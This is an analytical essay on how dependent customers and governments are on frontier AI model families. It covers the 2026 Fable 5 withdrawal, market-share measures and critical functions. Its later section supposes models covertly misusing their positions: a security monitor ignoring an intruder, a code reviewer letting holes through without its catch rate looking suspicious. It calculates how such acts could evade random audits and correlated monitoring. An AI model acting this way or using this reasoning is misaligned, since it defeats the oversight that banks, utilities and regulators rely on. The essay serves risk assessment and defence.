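When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers had almost no warning. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The programmer Simon Willison had a script that called Fable 5 once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, less than five hours later. In the error message, Anthropic told him to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model.

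Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check which ones were foreign nationals, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. A government that wants to restrict only some users may therefore cut off all of them.

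The government first let trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 to customers on its own platforms on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was still returning, and that subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July.

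Accounts of the harm to customers are mostly general. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that companies which had already built Fable 5 into their systems might experience interruptions. It was especially concerned about systems that automatically adopt the newest model, since a company might not know it had started to rely on that model. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion article by an executive of a technology services company, claims that many organisations lost a business-critical capability overnight, but doesn't name any of them.

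Few organisations are likely to have suffered badly, because the models had been on the market for only three days. A bank could hardly have tested one in that time, let alone given it an important function and dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Most customers who needed a replacement could also stay with Anthropic. They already had a contract, an account and permission to send the company their data, so a simple program might need only a different model name. The withdrawal therefore did not show whether OpenAI or Google had enough spare computing capacity for all of Anthropic's customers.

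Some users would have needed longer to switch. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check first whether their data rules, promises to customers or industry regulations required a review. Opus 4.8 might also have been worse at the most difficult tasks, which were presumably why some customers had chosen Fable 5. But people who had managed with the older model on 8 June could probably do so again on 13 June.

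Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If that many people could use it, the model had enormous reach, but as far as anyone has documented, its withdrawal did little to disrupt users' lives. This fits the view that replaceability matters more than reach. It is a weak test of that view, though, because a model that had done the same work for two years might have been much harder to replace. The episode also can't show what would happen if every Claude model stopped.

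The clearest leverage was the government's over Anthropic. The company disagreed with the order but complied, and it regained its market after tightening the models' safeguards and offering the government expanded early access, according to ITPro. The commerce secretary said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable was aligned with American interests (Fortune, 2026). The government could stop Anthropic from selling its best models, while Anthropic had no comparable way to hurt the government. A government can evidently gain leverage over a company by controlling access to a valuable product it makes, even when users have good alternatives.

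### How long the Pentagon needed

The Pentagon had been using Claude for some time when it quarrelled with Anthropic in early 2026. It wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label.

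Trump and Hegseth gave the Pentagon up to six months to move to other models, which is the closest thing to an official estimate of how long it would take to replace Claude there. That is far longer than Willison would have needed to change a model name, and twice as long as the hypothetical bank needed to replace its payments model. But six months was the time allowed, and nobody measured it as the time needed. Officials may have chosen a round number that sounded firm. Some offices could probably switch in a week, and others might have missed the deadline.

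A planned transition is also much easier than a sudden withdrawal. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it tested a rival, just as Germany could keep burning Russian gas while it looked for other suppliers. If Anthropic had switched Claude off that evening, the military would have had to choose between working without a model and using a replacement it hadn't properly tested.

Before the deadline, government officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct companies to supply what national defence needs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that officials were treating the company as a security risk in one threat and Claude as essential to national security in the other. The contradiction may have been only a negotiating tactic, but it is also what one might expect from a customer that disliked depending on a supplier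 and could not leave it immediately.

The government chose to replace Claude rather than accept Anthropic's two restrictions, even though replacing the models might take half a year. OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work around the same time, which made leaving easier. Whatever leverage Anthropic had was not enough, surely in part because the customer was a government, which could retaliate against the company in ways that a hospital or a bank could not.

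According to Logistics Viewpoints' *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Anthropic responded to the supply-chain label by arguing that modern models often run on cloud systems in many places, so officials should judge the resilience of that wider infrastructure rather than of each developer. This is a reasonable reply if the danger is a fire in one data centre, but it doesn't help if the provider refuses a task or a government orders it to stop, because either decision can apply to every data centre at once.

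## How much AI work does each family do, and who runs the critical functions?

It is unclear how much work Claude was doing for the customers who lost Fable 5, or for the Pentagon. Estimates for the whole AI market are much easier to find, but they differ on which family is largest, mostly because they count different things.

### The leader depends on the unit

Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs at 55% in September 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. Over the same year, OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31% and Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo is an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic. The study drew on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US companies, according to a Chinese news report, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

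Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, counts how many of its customers pay each AI provider. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian (2026), reports that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. A firm with one subscription counts the same as a firm that spends millions. The data also leans heavily towards American companies, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes.

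The order is very different on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of models through one account. In the week of 19 October 2026, 26.5% of its requests went to the Chinese company DeepSeek, 18.5% to OpenAI and 5.5% to Anthropic.

We can also compare providers by how many companies build mainly on each one. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, the journalist Matt Marshall (2026) reports a VentureBeat survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for running AI agents. OpenAI came first with 33%, ahead of Google with 24% and Anthropic with 11%. Of the businesses that used OpenAI's platform, 69% made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. A company's choice of main platform may be a better sign of dependence than its spending, because a company that switches platforms has to rebuild the way its agents work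 together.

OpenAI also claims 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). In the table, a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| What the source counts | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | Source and date | Source's interest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Business spending on APIs | 55% | 31% | 9% | – | Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Has invested in Anthropic |
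| Firms that pay the provider | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | – | Kharazian, October 2026 | Ramp sells tools for managing AI spending |
| Main platform for agents | 11% | 33% | 24% | – | Matt Marshall, August 2026 | VentureBeat ran the survey itself |
| Requests | 5.5% | 18.5% | Probably 20.1% | 26.5% | OpenRouter, week of 19 October 2026 | Earns money from this traffic |
| Tokens in one week, counting only models in the top ten | 8.2 trillion | 9 trillion | None in top ten | 52.8 trillion | OpenRouter, October 2026 | Earns money from this traffic |
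| Weekly users | – | 1.2 billion | – | – | OpenAI, via Freedom Bunker, late 2026 | OpenAI was trying to raise money |

Anthropic ranks first by business spending and by number of paying firms, but fifth by requests. Estimates of spending also disagree. Menlo put Anthropic ahead in 2025, while a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, apparently from around the end of that year, estimated that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, so each investment firm found that a company it had invested in was ahead. Neither firm necessarily did anything improper, since they asked different companies and may have counted different kinds of spending, but I would not rely much on either figure alone.

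### Tokens and dollars are not work

None of these figures measures the share of AI work that a family does. Suppose two models each review a thousand contracts equally well. The first uses 20,000 tokens per contract at $10 per million tokens, or 20 cents per contract. The second uses 100,000 tokens per contract at 50 cents per million, or 5 cents per contract. The first model then accounts for 80% of the spending and the second for 83% of the tokens, although each did half of the work.

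Actual prices differ by less than that, but still by a factor of about five. Menlo's study found that open-source models, which other companies can download and run, accounted for 19% of US companies' token use but only 4% of their spending. According to 岳, the average price per million tokens was $0.13 for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. The split is close to the one Brookings cited.

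At those average prices, the two DeepSeek models in OpenRouter's weekly top ten would have cost their users about $6.9 million, and Claude Opus 5.5 about $5.8 million. Opus is probably more expensive than the average closed model, so DeepSeek's lead of more than six to one in tokens could easily disappear when usage is measured in dollars.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that only 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used platforms of this kind in June 2026, and 96.4% of those also used OpenAI or Anthropic. If a company sent a million product descriptions through OpenRouter to a cheap model and gave its difficult programming directly to Claude, OpenRouter's figures would include only the product descriptions.

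The unit also changes how concentrated the market looks. The HHI is about 4,070 for business spending on APIs, where two companies have most of the market, and about 1,630 for requests on OpenRouter, where the field is fairly crowded.

Leverage also depends on whether anyone can take the model away. Of what US companies spend on open-source models, 89% goes to Chinese models, including 61% to Moonshot's Kimi alone. If Moonshot stopped serving Kimi, other companies could keep running the copies they had already downloaded. If a closed model had the same share, its provider's threat to withdraw it would be much stronger.

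A direct measure of each family's work might be the total time competent people would have needed to do it. That would be hard to estimate even for one company, and it would have to include models that people use without paying for them or knowing their names. The broad family's 40% is therefore a useful assumption in an example, but we can't tell from these figures whether any real family has reached it.

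### Heavy users and everyone else

Spending on AI is extremely uneven. In Kharazian's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. These businesses are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The typical firm in this group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32.

An open withdrawal would hurt the heavy users most, at least directly. But they also have some leverage, because a provider that lost even a few of them would lose a lot of revenue. The median firm has no such influence. It might manage well without AI, but we can't infer that from its $16 bill, just as we couldn't infer from a small plastering bill that builders could do without plasterers.

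Many firms already pay more than one provider. In October, 44.8% of firms on Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both companies. That is about half of the firms that paid for AI. In February, Kharazian (2026) put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year earlier.

This may not mean that firms have working fallbacks, because he also suggested that different teams within a firm might simply prefer different models. If the engineers use Claude and the sales staff use GPT, the firm has accounts with both providers but may never have tried running either team's work on the other model. Its lawyers have already approved both contracts, which would still save some time in an emergency.

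Providers don't seem to have locked their customers in with contracts. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian reports that businesses that have seen such contracts say the customer has the stronger negotiating position, and that switching between models is getting easier. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, so many customers can presumably cut their bills by sending fewer requests. Ramp profits when companies shop around, so its claims call for some caution. Even so, the evidence suggests that a 55% share of spending does not yet let a provider dictate terms to ordinary business customers.

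Whether staff could take over from a model depends partly on how closely they work with it now. Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use follows the working week, and conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would have about 14% of the week's tokens. Its share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Menlo Ventures reports that agents account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, which suggests that a lot of AI now works without people, but the weekly pattern is evidence against this.

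Both findings could be right, since an employee who starts an agent on a weekday morning may generate a huge number of tokens within a few hours. The weekly pattern is better evidence of when people start agents than of whether they supervise them. An agent that answers customers will be busiest when customers are awake, even if no employee checks its answers. Still, if most agents run while employees are at work, somebody would notice a withdrawal quickly and might be able to do the most urgent work by hand.

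### Code review

Finding out who runs a critical function requires looking at the function itself, because shares of spending don't measure control. In each function, it matters whether AI only advises people or can also act, and what kind of AI it is. Older machine learning systems learn from past data to make narrow predictions, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the probability that a payment is fraudulent. They aren't part of the Claude, GPT or Gemini families, so heavy use of "AI" in a function may give those families no control over it.

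Code review is the function where language models matter most. Before a company adds a change to its software, automatic tests usually run and somebody reads the change for mistakes. A model can do much of this reading. It usually leaves comments for a person, who decides whether to accept the change, but a company can also let it approve small changes by itself. Older programs called static analysers check code against fixed rules and don't need a language model.

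The available market figures cover coding in general. Businesses spend $34 billion a year on AI coding products, according to Menlo Ventures, and $24 billion of that goes to the AI labs' own coding agents, up from $1 billion a year earlier. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies share 70% of the market and that one company's assistant has more than half. The two companies are presumably Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex.

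These figures don't measure how much code review each family controls, since a company may write its code with Claude and have people or GPT review it. The figures could also understate how much the market depends on a few families, because many of the companies that share the other $10 billion rent their models from the same labs.

AI models probably do a larger share of the work in AI developers' own engineering than in any other field. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its software) in May 2026. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic sells Claude to programmers. It also does not show who or what reviewed the code, which matters a good deal if the writer and the reviewer might share the same faults. Other companies are probably well behind, because Anthropic's engineers have unusually good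 access to the model.

Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how well Anthropic would cope without Claude. Claude's control share could be 80% whether the company produces as much code as it did when people wrote nearly all of it, or five times as much. In the first case, the engineers could perhaps go back to writing the code themselves. In the second, if they could write only as much as before, they would produce only a fifth of the current amount.

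The same applies to review. A team that used to read 100 changes a week may now receive 400 because AI writes so many of them. If the team loses its AI reviewer, it can read a quarter of the changes carefully, skim all of them, or delay most of them. Delay seems safest for most software, but it would be a poor choice for a fix to a security hole that attackers are already using, so the team would need to decide which changes to read first.

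A rival model is a better fallback than people in one respect, because it can read all 400 changes. Switching to it should be fairly easy if the reviewer only comments on changes, but slower if the reviewer can approve and deploy them.

### Security monitoring

Every day, a large company's computers produce millions of records of who logged in, which programs ran and where data went. Fixed rules and older machine learning pick out the suspicious ones. They might flag an accountant who normally works in Leeds but downloads the whole customer database from another country at three in the morning. Security software can then block a program or disconnect a computer from the network within seconds.

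Language models arrived later and mostly help the people who read the alerts by explaining what happened, collecting related records and drafting a report. Some products also let them close false alarms or isolate a computer, so whether a model only advises or also acts depends on the permissions each customer has given.

It is often hard to tell from outside which model family a company relies on. Google uses Gemini in its own security products, and Microsoft built Security Copilot on OpenAI's models, so a company may rely on GPT for its security without a contract with OpenAI. Menlo Ventures found that established software companies have 91% of the market for AI products in IT, compared with 4% in coding. Businesses buying AI for IT usually get it as part of software from a familiar supplier, and the invoice names that supplier whichever model the software uses.

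If the language model stops, the rules and the older detection software keep running, but the analysts have to read more alerts themselves. If a company gets 1,000 alerts a day and its ten analysts can each examine 50, the backlog would grow by 500 every day. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce the number of alerts, but the company would miss some attacks.

Attackers who heard about the withdrawal might choose that week to strike. The harm could be much greater than the cost of the extra staff time. A public withdrawal would be worse in this respect than one that outsiders didn't notice. A company could prepare by keeping its old procedure for sorting alerts and using it for one day every few months.

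Control over the older layer probably matters more now than control over the language models. CrowdStrike's security software was able to crash the computers it protected because it had deep access to them, and a chatbot that only made comments could not have done so. This would change if companies gave language models similar access, such as permission to install fixes on thousands of machines without approval.

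### Grid control

The strongest claims about AI in infrastructure come from Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to replace human workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse course. They compare this shift to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

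The jobs involved in controlling a power grid use AI to very different degrees. Supply has to match demand at every moment, or the frequency of the current drifts away from 60 hertz in North America or 50 in Europe. Automatic controls correct small differences by signalling power stations every few seconds to produce slightly more or less. Every few minutes, another program calculates which power stations should run to keep the total cost low without overloading any line. These programs act on the grid, but they mostly use fixed equations and ordinary mathematical optimisation, and no language model.

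Older machine learning is useful for forecasting demand, wind and sunshine. These forecasts are formally only advice, but the programs that choose which power stations run use them as input. If the forecasting model disappeared, operators could use a simpler forecast and keep more power stations running in reserve. This would cost money and waste fuel, but need not cause a blackout. The more a grid relies on wind and solar power, the more expensive this fallback becomes.

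So far, language models seem to do supporting work on the grid, such as searching manuals, summarising fault reports and helping with planning studies. If that is right, none of the large families has a high control share of the grid's moment-to-moment operation. Pendleton and colleagues can still be right that AI is becoming essential, because "AI" includes forecasting and fault detection as well as chatbots. But anyone who cites their paper as evidence of Claude's or GPT's leverage would first have to show that those models do the essential work.

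Software that only advises people can still cause harm. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working without anyone noticing. The software did not control the power lines, but it was supposed to tell the operators when something was wrong, and without it they did not realise that they were losing one line after another. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. There were other causes, including trees that had grown too close to the lines, but the operators might have acted in time if they had known that they could not trust their screens.

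A model that summarised alarms for grid operators could be in the same position. The operators could fall back on the raw alarms, but only if they knew they needed to and were still practised enough to read hundreds of them quickly.

Pendleton and colleagues also stress that AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator used a model in a distant data centre to help restore power, a large blackout might cut the connection just when the operator needed it. Data centres have emergency generators, so this wouldn't necessarily happen. Still, an operator would be unwise to include a remote model in its plan for restarting the grid unless it had tested the plan with the connection switched off.

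They contrast a utility with a bank, where an AI model's failure might only cause an unneeded fraud alert. That is fair for a single mistake, but it greatly understates the harm of losing a model that most banks use to approve payments. The comparison therefore depends on how many banks the failure affects at once.

### Payments

When a customer taps a card, the shop's payment company sends a request through a card network to the customer's bank, which approves or declines it, usually within a second or two. Banks have used neural networks to look for card fraud since the early 1990s. Modern systems score each payment on details such as the amount, the place and the customer's past spending. If the score is too high, the bank's system can decline the payment without a person approving the decision.

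Language models mostly do tasks related to this decision, such as answering customers who ask why a card didn't work, gathering evidence for disputed payments and helping programmers maintain the software. They generally don't make the decision itself, partly because it has to be made quickly and partly because a bank needs to be able to predict and explain which payments it will refuse.

Cost may not keep language models out of this work for long. If a model read 1,000 tokens about a payment at Menlo's average price for closed models, the check would cost about $0.0007. Checking a billion payments a day would cost $700,000, which is much more than scoring them with an older system but small compared with the value of the payments. A bank might start by sending a language model only the one payment in a hundred that is hard for the older system to judge. The language model would then make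 a large share of the difficult decisions, even though it handled few of the payments.

The invented payments family therefore doesn't describe today's card systems. A company that supplies fraud scores to many banks would be a closer match, even if its software were unrelated to GPT or Claude. Card systems also have established fallbacks. If a bank's computers don't respond, a card network can approve or decline payments for it under simple rules the bank chose in advance. This keeps most small purchases going, although it lets through some fraud and may refuse large payments.

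The best official evidence about finance as a whole is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Only 17% of their AI uses involved foundation models, the class that includes large language models. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

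Firms had bought about a third of their AI uses from other companies, up from 17% in 2022. CMS's *BoE/FCA* reports that the three most common suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers.

The 44% is the survey's closest figure to a control share, but it is only a rough proxy. It counts how often firms named a supplier, so a model that sorts emails may count as much as one that approves loans. It also combines three suppliers, some of which may have sold older machine learning. The higher figure for cloud providers suggests that banks with different models could still depend on the same data centres. To protect itself from a cloud failure, a bank would need to check where its second model ran as well as who made it.

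techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) reports that 55% of the AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Fully autonomous decisions were much less common, though The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that some firms allowed them. It also reports that 46% of firms only partially understood the AI they used. Firms expected dependence on outside suppliers to increase risk to the whole financial system more than any other factor over the next three years. They also expected more risk from "hidden" models inside other products.

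A bank that only partly understands its AI would struggle to estimate how long replacing it would take. It may not know which of its suppliers use the same model, or which decisions would stop if that model disappeared. These results are from 2024, before the large growth in spending that Menlo describes. The Bank and the FCA scheduled a fourth survey for 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). An increase in the share of foundation models would matter more for the large families than a further rise in the number of firms using some kind of AI.

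### The model behind the product

None of these figures measures the control share of Claude, GPT, Gemini or any other family in code review, security monitoring, grid control or payments. The coding figures measure spending on products, and the British survey combines many functions and kinds of AI. This gap isn't evidence that the control shares are low or high.

Counting suppliers, the easiest way to fill the gap, could be badly misleading because several suppliers may rent the same model. For example, if twenty electricity companies buy security monitoring from five suppliers that have four customers each, every supplier has 20% of the market, which looks healthy. But if four of those suppliers rent the same model, one family has a control share of 80%. The electricity companies might not know this, and each supplier would know only about its own product.

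To find the 80%, somebody would have to ask the suppliers which model each product uses, and ask again whenever a supplier changed models. A supplier could send each request to whichever model was cheapest that hour, so its answer might be out of date within hours. The electricity companies would have to say what the model may do without a person's approval, and how long they managed without the model in their last test.

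## Does the answer change when a model misuses its position in secret?

A tested fallback protects a company much better from a withdrawal than from covert misuse, because nobody has a reason to switch to the fallback while the model seems to work. If an electricity company's security model secretly ignored one particular intruder, the company would keep paying for the service and might give the model more to do.

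For a withdrawal, the total damage was roughly the loss per day times the days needed to replace the model. Covert misuse also continues until somebody notices it:

total damage ≈ harm per day × (days to notice + days to replace)

Suppose a payments model secretly lets through fraud that costs a bank $100,000 a day, and the bank takes 200 days to notice. If it then needs 90 days to install another model, it loses $29 million. A standby that could take over in five days would reduce the loss to $20.5 million, or by 29%. The same standby would cut the cost of a withdrawal by 94%, because the bank would notice a withdrawal immediately. Detecting the fraud sooner would save more than the standby does. If the bank noticed after 20 days but still needed 90 to replace the model, it would lose $11 million.

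The formula is less useful when the harm comes all at once. A model could do its job honestly for three years and then send a large sum to the wrong account, with no earlier sign for anyone to notice. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that neither detection nor an ability to undo mistakes can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that reviewers can't stop the irreversible action before it happens, so it doesn't cover a bank that holds large transfers for a day for review.

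Rivals still give some protection. If five families share a function equally, one that secretly misbehaves affects only a fifth of it, so the family's share of the function still matters. A customer can also give the same work to two models and compare the results, though this costs more and most customers probably wouldn't bother. Users' ability to leave, which is central to the chokepoint answer, matters less here than it does for a withdrawal.

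### Services and checks

Some functions deliver a service that outsiders can see. Shoppers complain when their cards don't work, and they have bank statements that the payments model didn't write. If a model mismanaged a power grid, the lights might go out. Even so, a model that blocked one in ten donations to a political party might escape notice for a long time, because each donor would assume that their own card had failed.

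Code review and security monitoring check other people's work, and they mostly produce approval or silence. A monitor that ignores an intruder sends the same report as one that finds no intruders. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 changes a year, of which 100 contain a security hole, and normally catches 90 of the holes. If it deliberately lets one more through, its success rate falls from 90% to 89%. Nobody would find that suspicious, and in practice nobody could calculate the rate, because they wouldn't know how many holes there were.

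A compromised checker can also delay the discovery of trouble elsewhere. Suppose the bank would normally notice the fraud after 20 days because its security monitor flags the unusual payments. If the monitor doesn't flag them, the bank has to wait for other evidence, which takes 200 days. Its loss rises from $11 million to $29 million, even though the monitor never handled a payment. The alarm software that failed in Ohio in 2003 had a similar effect by accident.

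This makes control shares harder to interpret. A family that authorises no payments but reviews 80% of the code in banks' payment systems has some influence over payments, including those a rival's model approves. A regulator who measured each function separately would miss this influence. So would one who looked at spending, because reviewing code costs little compared with the value of the payments that depend on it.

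Anthropic processed 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap was apparently an accident, so nobody was trying to hide it. A model or an insider that wanted to disable a check would presumably take more care to avoid being noticed.

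### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024 a person came close to misusing a position of this kind on a very large scale. XZ Utils is free data-compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system. According to the security company Akamai, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for almost two years and built enough credibility to become a maintainer. Maintainers decide which changes go into the software, so Tan was now one of the people responsible for catching malicious code.

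Tan then added a well-hidden backdoor. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* says it would have let an attacker run any code on an affected computer through OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. The backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library* reports that it was only weeks away from reaching the main releases of Debian and Red Hat, the two biggest Linux distributions. LWN thought Freund had probably caught it before anyone could exploit it.

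Freund found the backdoor by accident while investigating a delay of about half a second, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. It also puts the number of servers at risk in the hundreds of millions. That figure is hard to verify, but the number would clearly have been very large.

The case supports the view that a position can matter much more than overall share. Tan did a negligible fraction of the world's programming, and other compression software existed, but users had no reason to switch to it. The case is weaker evidence about how often such plans succeed, since people know about this one because it failed and can't count any that nobody has found.

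Tan needed almost two years to win the trust of one project, while thousands of projects might trust a popular model from the day it came out because they already trusted its predecessor. Freund's discovery was possible because anyone could read the code of XZ Utils, but outsiders usually can't examine a bank's software, let alone the inside of the model that reviews it.

### One act or three hundred

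Whether holding many positions helps a secret plan depends on how many acts the plan needs. Suppose each act has a 1% chance of discovery, and discovering any of them ends the plan. A plan that needs one act then has a 99% chance of staying hidden, while a plan that needs 300 has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. On this assumption, a model family that reviews the code of one crucial system is more dangerous than one that would have to bias its advice in hundreds of companies.

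Now suppose that any one success is enough, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. More positions then mean more chances, and the same arithmetic favours the family with the larger share:

| Number of acts | All must stay hidden: chance that they do | Any one success is enough: chance of at least one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 50 | 61% | 39% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% |

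The last column ignores the possibility that somebody discovers a failed attempt and stops the rest. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that somebody discovers it first. If a model makes up to *n* attempts one after another, its chance of succeeding before discovery is:

s/(s + d) × [1 − (1 − s − d)ⁿ]

Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (*s*) and a 1% chance of discovery (*d*), and discovery stops further attempts. The chance of success is then 4.7% with ten attempts and 33% with 300. More attempts can't raise it above a third, because discovery is twice as likely as success. But if all 300 attempts happen before anybody can react, discovering one doesn't stop the others, and the chance of at least one success is 78%. Extra positions therefore help a model most when it can act faster than people can investigate.

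A large plan also leaves more evidence. Suppose a model tilts 1% of ten million contracts in favour of one company. An auditor who reads 300 contracts at random and recognises every tilted one she reads has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only a tenth of them, her chance is 26%. If the model tampers with only one important contract out of the ten million, the same audit has a 0.003% chance of including it. Random audits protect much better against broad misuse than against a single well-placed act.

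A provider or an insider could sometimes avoid this trade-off between reach and secrecy by changing the model itself, which may take only one act but affects every customer who uses that model. A large family would then have the reach of many positions, and the misuse would be as hard to detect as misuse of a single position, at least until the altered model began to do harm that its many customers might notice.

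All of these figures are calculated as if the acts were independent, which they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company's monitoring cannot detect this kind of act at all, and a 10% chance that it can, in which case it catches each act with a probability of 10%. The average chance of discovery is still 1% per act. But a plan with 300 acts would stay hidden about 90% of the time, compared with 5% under independence, because monitoring that misses the first act will probably miss the others.

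Dependence also weakens the argument that more positions mean more chances. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a method works nowhere and a 10% chance that it works in a tenth of places. A single attempt then succeeds 1% of the time, and 300 attempts give at least one success about 10% of the time, compared with 95% under independence. Having many positions still makes a success about ten times as likely as having one, but the advantage is far smaller than the table implies.

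### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

An obvious defence is to have one company's model check the work of another's. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of security holes. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of holes get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the holes the first one missed, 5% get past both. The second reviewer is still worth having, but it catches half of the remaining holes when the customer may have expected nine tenths.

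*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether models fail together. It uses answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. It measures agreement only on questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because good models will naturally agree on right answers.

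When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. On HELM, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. On Hugging Face, the difference was nearly 7 points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this similarity could be due to faulty answer keys, since good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

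Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well applicants fitted jobs, and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, the figure was around 20%. This suggests that an applicant whom one model rejects can't count on another model to disagree. The 20% doesn't measure mistakes, because many of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

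Shared mistakes matter most when models check each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that corrects for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions and they choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46, where zero would mean that they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

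They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Meta Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

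Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that continues, a reviewer from a rival company will become less of an independent check as people rely more on AI reviewers.

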